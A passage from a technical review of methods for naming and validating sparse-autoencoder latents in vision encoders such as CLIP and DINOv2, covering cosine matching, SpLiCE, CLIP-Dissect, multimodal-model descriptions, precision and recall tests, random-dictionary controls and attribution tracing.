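| Standard TopK autoencoder | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| Group-sparse | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| Group-sparse with random switching-off | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| Original CLIP embedding | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The new training helps on all three datasets, but on ImageNet it recovers only a small part of what the standard autoencoder lost.

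Kaushik and colleagues also counted shared latents, meaning those active for at least one image and at least one caption among 10,000 COCO pairs. A standard dictionary had 5,364 out of 8,192, and the group-sparse penalty raised this to 6,987. This criterion is lenient, because a latent that responds to thousands of images and a single caption counts as shared. The standard dictionary's count is therefore compatible with Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding.

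Their evidence on names is a single example. They trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and listed the seven concepts whose dictionary vectors best matched its weights. They took each name from a vocabulary of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases, choosing the most similar entry as Rao and colleagues had done. The list included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron" with the standard dictionary, and "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with the group-sparse one. The second list makes much more sense, and it suggests that the classifier associates blonde hair with women. However, a sensible list isn't necessarily correct, and the example doesn't show whether the improvement comes from better names or better latents.

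Lee and colleagues object that the group-sparse penalty forces two different directions into one. They work out a simplified case with one concept whose image and text directions have cosine similarity ρ. When λ is small, the best solution keeps two separate latents. Above a certain value, the two merge into one latent whose vector points halfway between the original directions, and the reconstruction loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length. If λ is larger still, the latent stops responding.

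For the baseball pair, where ρ is 0.58, merging would lose 21% of the squared length. But the merged vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the text direction, up from 0.58 for the image direction. Merging should therefore make the latent easier to name, though it harms the reconstruction. Whether to merge depends on whether the user cares more about readable names or about representing the image embedding faithfully.

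Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the directions separate. They train one autoencoder per modality and afterwards match each image latent with a text latent, choosing the one-to-one matching that maximises the total correlation of their activations. They compared the methods on a smaller CLIP encoder, keeping the total number of parameters equal:

| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
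|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching latents after training is clearly better for finding captions and keeps the reconstruction error low, while the group-sparse penalty is slightly better for classification. The matches can also be used to name image latents. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, Lee and colleagues found the text latent whose activation rose most when a caption mentioned the object, then used the matching image latent to represent that object. Adding that image latent's dictionary vector to the embeddings of other images moved them towards images of the object more reliably than the methods that align latents during training did. Naming latents this way avoids comparing an image direction with a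 text direction but, unlike the original procedure, requires captioned images.

### Building sparsity into CLIP itself

All these methods try to repair a mismatch left by CLIP's training. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a new CLIP model whose embeddings are already sparse, so it needs no autoencoder. They changed the usual recipe by widening the final embedding 72-fold, from 768 numbers to 55,296, and passing it through a ReLU. The training objective is still to match images with their captions.

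The ReLU and the wider embedding are both necessary. In small-scale tests, adding the ReLU without widening the embedding lowered accuracy, and widening the embedding without the ReLU didn't make it sparse or improve accuracy. In the full-size models, trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, fewer than 1% of the numbers in an embedding are above zero.

Each number now serves as a latent, and both encoders produce it. Qin and colleagues can therefore name a latent without comparing directions. They run a vocabulary of 98,619 words through the text encoder and see which words activate the latent most. They report that the top words and top images agree closely for most latents, and that most latents respond to both images and text. The "dog" latent, for example, responds to photographs, abstract logos and printed text.

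A person still has to interpret the top words. One unit responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, but the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. Qin and colleagues call it "British", a name that automatically picking a single top word would not have produced. Another unit responds to both dog roses and rose hips. The names also apply only to the finished model. One unit responded to "goatee" early in training, later to "Ryan Gosling", and finally to "David Beckham".

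To compare coherence, the researchers took all the images that activate a unit and used the original CLIP encoder to compute the average similarity between pairs. On ImageNet, the sparser of their two models scored 0.559, compared with about 0.52 for two published autoencoders and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The advantage on this measure is modest, and one of the two autoencoders was built on a smaller CLIP encoder.

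Sparsity had little effect on accuracy. The less sparse of the two models averaged 75.6% over six zero-shot benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. It scored slightly lower on ImageNet (77.1% compared with 78.0%) and was also worse at matching images with captions on COCO, where it ranked the correct caption first for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7%. The wider final layer gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or from those extra parameters.

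This is an attractive option for someone starting a new project if a sparse model is available or they have the resources to train one. It doesn't help anyone who needs to understand a classifier built on an existing CLIP model because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, findings from the sparse model don't directly transfer to the ordinary one.

### Starting from words instead

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, avoids the naming problem by using word embeddings as the dictionary. Its 15,000 entries are the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a large web dataset, after removing near-duplicates. Given an image embedding z, the method looks for non-negative weights w that minimise

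‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

where the columns of C are the word embeddings. This resembles the loss of a sparse autoencoder, but C is fixed and there is nothing to train. The result is typically 5 to 20 words per image, each with a weight.

Because of the modality gap, a sum of text embeddings with positive weights can't easily reach the image cone. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from z and the average word embedding from C, and rescale everything to length 1. Skipping this step worsened the results on all three of their measures, including zero-shot accuracy. They also tested the assumption that CLIP embeddings add up by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and trying to express the canvas's embedding as a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The best weights were nearly equal, as they had hoped, but the cosine similarity between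 the sum and the true embedding was only about 0.76.

The decompositions often make sense. ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers decompose into "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The decomposition of monarch butterflies includes "lilac flowers", and the researchers found purple flowers in nearly half of the monarch validation images. Known names also make editing easy, and Bhalla and colleagues used them to remove background signals from Waterbirds.

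SpLiCE can only find concepts in its dictionary of common one- and two-word phrases. Many ImageNet classes are animals that no such phrase describes, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly when the researchers added the class names to the dictionary. The reconstructions retain much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but their cosine similarity to the original embeddings is often no better than with a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the missing part to non-semantic information. A learned dictionary could keep that part and might reveal a cue in it that nobody thought to name, such as a hospital's metal token.

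A sparse autoencoder therefore suits an engineer who doesn't yet know what a classifier might be relying on, while SpLiCE suits one who can list the candidates. SpLiCE can also name things that aren't in the image. For example, it may give the word "poodle" a positive weight because the word's embedding helps to reconstruct the image, even if the image contains no poodle.

### How many latents get a usable name

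Rao and colleagues named all 8,192 latents, but people rated only 15 of them. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same naming step, then checked the resulting concepts and found far fewer valid concepts than named latents.

Their autoencoder is called a Matryoshka autoencoder, after the nested dolls. During training, it reconstructs each embedding several times, using only its strongest latent, then its strongest 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds up the errors. Reconstructing with few latents encourages it to learn broad concepts, and the reconstructions with more latents add detail. One version gives more weight to errors from the reconstructions with few latents, which makes the activations sparser.

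For that version, Zaigrajew and colleagues report 140 valid concepts, or about 2.3% of the 6,144 latents in the dictionary they used in their demonstrations. The concepts include "smile", whose dictionary vector has a cosine similarity of 0.59 to the word's embedding, "trio", which responds to groups of three, and "germany".

The named latents are a small minority of the dictionary, and also of the latents active on a typical image. An average of 82.9% of latents are inactive on each ImageNet image, leaving about 1,050 active. Even if all 140 named concepts appeared in an image with that many active latents, at least 87% of its active latents would have no validated name.

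The figure depends on the vocabulary and on how strict the check is, and a sparser dictionary might do better. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that some latents don't correspond to simple concepts in their vocabulary, and they attribute weak activations to reconstruction requirements. An engineer can reasonably ignore many of these weak activations. If no word convincingly matches a strongly active latent, the next step is to look at the images that activate it.

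## Naming latents from the images that activate them

Matching dictionary vectors to words doesn't work for DINOv2, which has no text encoder, or for CLIP's inner layers. Even for CLIP's final embeddings, a single word may be too coarse, as it was for the two latents named "bridges". In these cases, the name has to come from the images that activate the latent. The older method is to find a word whose CLIP scores rise and fall with the latent's activation. The newer one is to ask a multimodal language model what the images have in common.

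### Matching activation patterns with CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name the units of any vision network with the help of a separate CLIP model. They run unlabelled images through the network and record how strongly a unit responds to each one. CLIP then scores every candidate word against every image, and the unit gets the word whose scores best follow its activations. Here is an invented example for a DINOv2 latent:

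| Image | Latent's activation | CLIP score for "fog" | CLIP score for "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge in fog | 9 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Field in fog | 8 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Bridge in sunshine | 0 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Cat indoors | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

"Fog" follows the activations and "bridge" doesn't, so the latent is named "fog". DINOv2 never has to produce anything comparable with text.

Cosine similarity between the columns seems the obvious measure, but it works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng instead score each word t by

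Σₓ log(1 + mₓ(p(t|x) − 1)) − log p(t)

Here p(t|x) is the probability CLIP assigns to word t for image x, out of all the candidates. The weight mₓ is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. The sum is high for a word that fits most of the top hundred images, and because mₓ stays below 1, a single image the word doesn't fit can't rule it out. The last term penalises words that fit the top images of units in general.

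They tested this on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for a class and the correct name is known. Using their score to choose among the 1,000 class names gave the right name for 95.0% of neurons, compared with 15.9% using cosine similarity. Inner neurons have no known correct name, so two people compared the names given to 500 random ones with the ten images that most activated each neuron. In their judgment, about 65.5% of the names fitted.

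The method can name a neuron even when no image shows its concept. Using a set of small images that contains no birds, it correctly named 22 of 59 bird-species neurons, presumably because CLIP and the classifier give slightly higher scores for heron, for example, to the same non-bird images.

When CLIP-Dissect misnames a neuron, it often uses a word for something that tends to accompany the real cue. One early neuron that probably detects stripes was named "zebra", and one that probably detects blue was named "underwater". Another responds to white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect missed. This is a serious weakness when auditing a classifier, since backgrounds are among the most common spurious cues. The method also averages a unit's activation over the whole image, so it ignores where the unit was active.

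### From top images to a description

A multimodal language model can name a latent with a phrase that isn't on any word list. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline for this that others have since adapted. Their latents come from LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, but the steps are the same for an image encoder.

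The first step is to collect the five images that activate a latent most, based on its average activation over an image's 576 patches. This average can miss small cues. If a latent is fully active on two patches and inactive elsewhere, its average is 0.35% of the maximum, so the image would rank below one with a faint 1% activation everywhere. For small cues such as a hospital's metal token, it is safer to rank images by their single most active patch.

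They then black out every patch where the latent is inactive and prompt a larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, to describe the common pattern in what remains. The model can decline if it finds none. To check the description, they shorten it to a phrase such as "train tracks" and have a segmentation model outline whatever matches. The average overlap between the outlined and active areas (intersection divided by union) was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random images. GPT-4o judged 89% of the descriptions it checked to be consistent with the active regions. People accepted only 75% of a smaller sample, so a language model may accept too many descriptions here.

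Blacking out patches also removes context. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, kept the masks but gave the describing model each image's question and answer from the dataset. They then used CLIP to rank all the descriptions against each latent's images. The latent's own description came first 45% of the time, up from 15% with Zhang and colleagues' procedure. However, the number of latents with a purely visual description fell from 1,391 to 470. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the difficult latents, which also leaves fewer descriptions to rank.

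Masking also assumes that a patch token represents its own patch. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, fed patch tokens from different encoders into a language model and looked at which token most strongly activated a concept such as "cat". That token lay within the box around the right object 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20.1% of the time with CLIP. The 20.1% doesn't apply to every CLIP dictionary, since CLIP did better with larger language models and PatchSAE's "hen" latent activated on the hens. It is still a good reason to show the describing model the whole image next to the masked one.

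### How PCBM-ReD labels and filters concepts

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) use descriptions to build a concept bottleneck model called PCBM-ReD. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings for each dataset. They wanted concepts specific enough to separate similar classes, so they used descriptions instead of cosine matching, which would also have been possible.

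The naming procedure starts with the 20 images that activate a latent most. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a fairly small multimodal model, describes each image in two stages. For a bird dataset, it is first prompted to name the species and list all the visual features that lead to that conclusion, then to summarize the bird's appearance without naming the species. DeepSeek-V3 then uses only the text of the 20 descriptions, ordered by activation, to propose ten concepts that the latent might be detecting.

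DeepSeek-V3 also rates the proposed concepts from 1 to 10, and Gong and colleagues keep those that score above 6. They prompt the model to give high scores to detailed, visible characteristics that distinguish the classes, and to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated background. Finally, they select a varied subset of the remaining concepts.

The results are much more detailed than single words. The explanations for a Forster's tern include "blue-gray plumage with white belly" and "orange legs and feet". But the explanations aren't always accurate. One of the top concepts for a Tibetan terrier is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". In the skin-lesion dataset, "mix of brown, black, gray colors" is the top concept for both a basal cell carcinoma and a harmless mole, so it does little to distinguish them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models may lack the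 vocabulary for such images.

PCBM-ReD uses the latents only to get its list of concepts. It then rewrites each image embedding as a weighted sum of the concepts' text embeddings, much as SpLiCE does with common words, and doesn't use the latents' activations as concept scores. Because the descriptions serve as a vocabulary, the classifier can come close to a linear probe's accuracy even if many of them are wrong about the latents they came from. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the names are right.

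### What the background filter can catch

The filter works when the text explicitly names a background. If the proposed concepts for a bird dataset include "a calm lake" or "dense bamboo", a language model can easily flag either as not describing a bird.

DeepSeek-V3 rates the concepts using only the task and the concepts' wording. It gets no images or activations, so it can't check what the latent responds to. Suppose a latent responds to lakes, and its top 20 images all show ducks on lakes. Because the earlier prompts are about the bird, the descriptions will probably mention flat bills and webbed feet and leave out the water. "A bird with webbed feet" then gets a high score, and the lake latent is named after a feature of the bird. Focusing the descriptions on the bird makes them useful for classification, but it also leaves out the evidence the filter needs to catch this error.

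Rejecting a concept may also fail to remove its information from the classifier. PCBM-ReD is designed to reproduce the image embedding closely, and in the main setup it may use 650 or more concepts per image for an embedding of 768 numbers. The remaining concepts can therefore probably reproduce much of the part of the embedding that represents the lake, even after "lake" is rejected. Testing the classifier on Waterbirds would show how much this matters, but none of the 11 datasets in the paper is designed to expose a spurious correlation.

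In the paper's user study, 39 volunteers rated explanations from 1 to 5. They saw a clearer causal link between explanation and prediction when the concepts had gone through the rating step. But they were judging whether the link made sense to them, and the classifier had got every image in the study right, so a plausible but wrong name like "webbed feet" would have scored well.

### Describing latents of medical encoders

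Latents are harder to name for medical scans, because the scans often come without captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on about 910,000 CT and MRI slices, using two image encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, DINOv2's successor.

The slices came from only 1,844 scans, almost 500 per scan on average, so a latent's top images could easily be neighbouring slices of one patient. To avoid this, Wesp and colleagues took the top 20 images and kept the five least alike. They gave these to MedGemma, a medical multimodal model, with information about the scan type, orientation, anatomy and patient, and asked for a description.

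The researchers then gave a second copy of MedGemma the same five images with five descriptions, four of which belonged to other latents. It ranked the right description first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 latents and 70 of 100 BiomedParse latents, where guessing would get 20. The test was fairly easy, because they had chosen the 100 latents whose top images were most consistent in which organs they showed. It also used the same images the description was based on, so it doesn't show whether the description fits any others.

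They also used the descriptions to search for images. Given a query, a language model picked the latents whose descriptions matched it and assembled a pattern of activations from them. The search returned the scans with the most similar activations. For "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient", the DINOv3 latents returned abdominal CT slices. The BiomedParse dictionary had no latent specific to abdominal CT, and the search returned images of the chest. Matching the patient's age remains an open problem. This was the only query reported, so we know that such a search can work but not how often. The paper's finding that five latents per image preserve 97.7% of retrieval quality comes from searching with an image, which doesn't involve the descriptions. The scans show only normal anatomy, so nobody yet knows whether the method would correctly describe a latent for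 a disease.

### What the strongest images leave out

All these descriptions are based on a latent's highest activations, but a linear classifier also uses the weaker ones. Oikarinen and Weng checked lower-ranked images for some of their most interpretable neurons. The neurons' names fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the names. Colour names fitted these lower-ranked images better than object names did, perhaps because the dataset contained few examples of each object.

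The images that activate a latent most strongly can also show a mix of concepts. If half of them show gulls and half show sailing boats, a model prompted for the common pattern may answer "white shapes above blue water". That description fits every image and sounds like a single concept, so a reader would be unlikely to guess that the latent responds to two different things. Zhang and colleagues let the model decline to answer, but PCBM-ReD always prompts for ten concepts, without that option.

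Researchers who describe the latents of language models have tried two remedies that would also suit images. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that samples 15 examples from the 1,000 that activate the latent most strongly, instead of taking only the very strongest. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds ten examples on which the latent is inactive, to show the describing model what the concept excludes.

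Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, provide a similar contrast within each image by dividing the image into a grid and captioning every cell. They then give a language model the captions and the latent's activation in each cell. If the lake cells score 9 and the duck cells score 0, the model has evidence, missing from PCBM-ReD's descriptions, that the latent responds to the lake rather than the duck. The quality of the names depends heavily on the cell size, and the language model still has no information about visual details that the captions omit.

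In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge how well explanations of neurons matched their activations across all images, not just the images that activated them most. The best method overall was Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted list of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It beat recent methods based on language models, so a longer description isn't necessarily a better one. A weighted list reads less smoothly, but it can show that a unit responds to several concepts.

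### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Requirements | Cost | Detail | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine matching | Dictionary vectors in CLIP's shared space, word list | One comparison per latent and word | A word or short phrase | A related word when the right one is missing, such as "prague" for a bridge |
| CLIP-Dissect | Unlabelled images, any CLIP model, word list | Under 4 minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50 | A word or short phrase | Something that accompanies the cue, such as "zebra" for stripes |
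| Multimodal description | Unlabelled images, large multimodal model | About 30 hours on two H100 GPUs for 5,000 latents | A phrase or sentence | A good description of the images that is wrong about the latent |

Lanza and colleagues' 30 hours include describing text inputs and evaluating the results, so describing images alone would take less time. At the same rate, PatchSAE's 49,152 latents would take about 300 hours.

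It therefore makes sense to run CLIP-Dissect on the whole dictionary and reserve the descriptions for latents that have a large influence on the classifier or a doubtful name. CLIP-Dissect's score helps to find the doubtful names. Oikarinen and Weng chose a cut-off for this score, and names fitted about 75% of the neurons above it but only 53% of those below. Between a fifth and a third of the neurons in their two networks fell below the cut-off.

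## Checking that a latent means what its name says

An engineer needs to answer three questions about a latent named "water". The first is whether it responds to one thing or to a mixture of unrelated things. The second is whether the name fits, since the latent might respond consistently to something else, such as blue surfaces. The third is whether water itself activates the latent in pictures of water, since it might instead be responding to the boats that lakes tend to have on them. Rao and colleagues' raters judged only images that activated each latent strongly, so they could not answer the third question.

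### Whether the latent responds to one thing

The simplest check is to look at images from across a latent's activation range. Suppose the top 20 images for "water" are all lakes, but the images at a tenth of the maximum activation are half lakes and half clear skies. The latent then responds either to both lakes and skies or to something they share, such as a smooth blue area.

Stevens and colleagues looked for a DINOv2 latent for Brazil and found one that was active on their pictures of Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. The CLIP latent they compared it with passed a stricter test, because it was active on Rio de Janeiro and the Brazilian flag but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Near misses like Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag are often more informative than further examples of the concept.

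Researchers would like to replace such inspection with a score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) tested the monosemanticity score described earlier on trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. The average score barely differed. The score's inventors designed it for single latents, so the average isn't quite a fair test, but a high average is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned concepts.

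Chiaburu and colleagues instead measure how well a latent's description predicts its activations on new images. The descriptions come from their grid-captioning method discussed earlier. A language model receives a latent's description and the cell captions of ten other images, five that activate the latent strongly and five random ones. It then predicts the latent's activation in each cell. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. An incoherent latent or a wrong description lowers the score.

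The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder type, image encoder and dataset. In one setup, shuffling the captions lowered it from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe. There is less evidence that the score matches human judgement. Survey participants did the same task for two latents, one for branches and one for water, and their scores on 14 images correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

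The monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores did not correlate with each other across the 27 combinations, and neither correlated strongly with measures such as reconstruction error. This may be partly because many of the dictionaries were far from sparse. About half of all latents were active at once in nine of them, and about a fifth in another nine. A low autointerpretability score can also mean that the captions left out the relevant detail. Neither score alone is a good basis for accepting or rejecting a latent.

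### Precision and recall for a "water" latent

Labelled images give a more direct test of a name. Precision is the share of images activating the latent that show the named concept. Recall is the share of images showing the concept that activate the latent. Suppose someone labels 1,000 photographs for water and blue sky, with these invented results:

| Content of the photograph | Photographs | Latent active |
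|---|---|---|
| Water and blue sky | 60 | 56 |
| Water, no blue sky | 40 | 24 |
| Blue sky, no water | 200 | 40 |
| Neither | 700 | 0 |

The latent is active on 120 photographs, of which 80 show water, so its precision is 80/120, or 67%. There are 100 photographs of water, so its recall is 80/100, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The separate rows show that the name leaves out the latent's response to blue skies. Every false alarm has a blue sky, and the latent is active on 93% of water photographs with a blue sky but only 60% of those without one. It does respond to water, since it is active on 24 water photographs without a blue sky. "Blue expanse" might be a better name, and the engineer could test it on photographs of grey rivers and blue walls.

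If the engineer raises the threshold to ignore weak activations, and 63 photographs of water and 7 of sky remain, precision rises to 90% and recall falls to 63%. F1 is almost unchanged at 0.74, so precision and recall are worth reporting separately. A linear classifier uses the weak activations too, so the engineer should also calculate precision and recall without a threshold.

Precision also depends on the mix of images. If there were 400 photographs of blue sky without water instead of 200, the same activation rates would produce 80 false alarms and a precision of 50%. The labelled images should therefore resemble those the classifier will receive.

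### Comparing whole dictionaries with human annotations

Klotz and colleagues applied this test to dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents for CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels were 312 bird attributes, from the collection used in the early bottleneck experiments, and the 80 COCO object categories. For each label, they looked for the latent with the highest F1 score, counting any activation above zero as a positive prediction.

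A search through thousands of latents will find some good matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that the best F1 scores of an untrained autoencoder rose steadily with dictionary size, so they subtracted these scores from those of the trained autoencoders. Someone searching for a "water" latent can reduce the problem by using one set of labelled images to choose the latent and another to measure its precision and recall.

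Several latents may also each cover part of a concept. If a dictionary has separate latents for lakes, rivers and the sea, each will have high precision and low recall for "water". Klotz and colleagues therefore build small groups of latents. They choose the latent that best matches the label, favouring precision over recall, and set aside the images it covers. They then choose another for the remaining images, and stop after three latents or when F1 no longer improves. An image counts as a match if any latent in the group is active. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents, but on the bird photographs they did much worse than linear probes trained on the original embeddings. Much of what the encoder represents about birds therefore doesn't appear as individual latents or small groups.

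Some mismatches are easy to understand from the images. The top images for one latent matched to "sports ball" were four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. Latents matched to orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts, so they represented the colour without its position. For "striped breast", the top images did show stripes, and some of the human labels were wrong.

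The tennis example shows a limit of precision and recall. If almost every ball in the collection appears in a tennis scene, a latent that responds to tennis will also score well under the name "sports ball". To separate the two, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. The final set has 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, with changes such as a plain breast becoming spotted, and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes with one kind of object removed.

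Each pair scores +1 if the matched latents switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 if nothing changes. The final score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. Suppose someone removes the lake from 100 photographs, and the "water" latent switches off in 70 and on in 2. The average is −0.68, so the final score is 0.68. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero.

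Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test even when they matched the labels better. For TopK autoencoders on the birds, the F1 scores kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was milder for DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but their advice may not apply to dictionaries trained on millions of images. On the bird photographs, two of their four autoencoder types reconstructed test images worse as the dictionary grew, which suggests they had too little training data.

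The edits also affected latents matched to attributes that nobody had changed, which switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but they make a latent's response to a single edited picture weak evidence of what the latent means.

### Random dictionaries as a control

A latent from a meaningless dictionary should fail these checks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it does by training autoencoders with some of their weights fixed at random values. Their main experiments used language models. These are the results for one autoencoder type on a small model, Gemma-2-2B:

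| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept prediction from one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary vectors kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary vectors fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to pick out the texts that activate it. The language model was right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one whose vectors stayed near their random starting values. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

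They conclude that good results on these measures don't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That seems right, but their claim that the random baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. Across all their settings, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept prediction and 20 of 30 on editing.

The vectors in the second row of the table are also less random than the row's description suggests. They only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so a vector could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its starting value (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is far higher than expected by chance in a space with 2,304 dimensions.

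A stricter control is to freeze the dictionary vectors completely. This hurt reconstruction and editing, but a single latent could still predict a concept almost as well as before, probably because training could still adjust the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. A latent's activations can therefore match its name even if its dictionary vector is meaningless. That may be acceptable in a concept bottleneck, which uses the activations, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to remove the concept by subtracting the vector.

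The evidence for image encoders is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random dictionaries for CLIP only by looking at images. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' matching and editing tests distinguished trained from untrained dictionaries, but their untrained autoencoder had random weights throughout, which made it a weaker baseline than a partly trained one.

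### What in the image activates the latent

In a patch-token dictionary, the patches where a latent is active may not show what it responds to, because each layer of a vision transformer mixes information between patches. By a late layer, the token for a duck's patch also contains information about the lake around it. A "water" latent could therefore be active on the duck, and an auditor looking at the activation map would conclude that a classifier using this latent relied on the bird rather than the water.

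Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trace a latent's activation at one token back through the autoencoder's encoder and every earlier layer of the image encoder. At each step, a method called AttnLRP divides the activation among the inputs that contributed to it, including the tokens that attention drew on. This gives each patch of the original image a score for its contribution to the activation.

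One latent, which Han and colleagues call "despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background of a picture. The tracing method attributed this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Han and colleagues report that the latent is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Neither the activation map nor a description of the floor patch would have shown this.

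A test of the method starts with a blank image and adds patches from the original, most important first. If the ranking is right, the latent's activation should recover quickly. It recovered faster with the traced patches than with the patches where the latent was most active, and AttnLRP worked better than three other attribution methods. But mostly blank images are unlike CLIP's training data, so the test doesn't prove that the same patches matter equally in an ordinary photograph.

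The researchers compared the two maps for the first 100 latents at each layer of a large CLIP model. The maps clearly disagreed for about 14% of latents at layer 22, the highest share of any layer, and for very few before layer 9. The researchers judged this by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective. Still, activation maps seem to be a reasonable first guess for most latents, and tracing is worth the extra computation for latents that strongly affect a classifier's decisions.

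### Predicting the effect of changing a latent

The tests so far concern what activates a latent. An engineer can also change the latent's activation and see whether the network's output changes as the name predicts. Like Li, Stevens and colleagues change one latent's contribution to an activation x and leave the rest as it was. If latent i changes from fᵢ to fᵢ′, the new activation is

x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

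where dᵢ is the latent's dictionary vector. Engineers can use the same operation to correct a classifier, but here it serves as an experiment.

When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a latent that seemed to represent blue feathers, a linear classifier on CLIP features changed its prediction for one picture from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. They also suppressed a "sand" latent in every patch of a beach scene, using DINOv2 with a classifier that labels each patch. The labels of the sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other labels hardly changed. If the latent had represented brightness, for example, the labels of other bright areas should have changed too.

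These examples are persuasive, but Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such predictions fail. Subtracting any large vector may alter a prediction, so some change in the output is easy to produce. A stronger experiment would record the expected class in advance, repeat the change on many images, and compare the results with those from subtracting an unrelated latent's vector, scaled to the same length.

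Suppressing a latent tests its effect on class scores but doesn't establish what activates it. If a latent named "water" activates on both lakes and skies, suppressing it may lower the "waterbird" score as predicted. The name would still be misleading, because the latent would also raise that score for a landbird photographed against a clear sky.

### A short checking procedure

An engineer can't run every test on every latent, so it makes sense to begin with those that have the most influence on the classifier. For a latent named "water", the checks could go as follows:

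1. List some near misses, such as blue skies, blue walls and boats on dry land, and include pictures of grey rivers and muddy ponds.
2. Look at images from several activation levels, together with some that don't activate the latent. If they show several unrelated things, no single name will do.
3. Label a random sample of images like those the classifier will receive, then calculate precision and recall. Look at the near misses separately, and repeat the measurement with a partly random dictionary.
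4. Cover or edit out the water in pictures that activate the latent. Do the same with the sky in other copies of the pictures, and compare how much the activation falls. With a patch-token dictionary, also trace the activation back to the input patches.
5. Predict how suppressing the latent will change the classifier's output, then test the prediction on many images, with an unrelated latent as a control.

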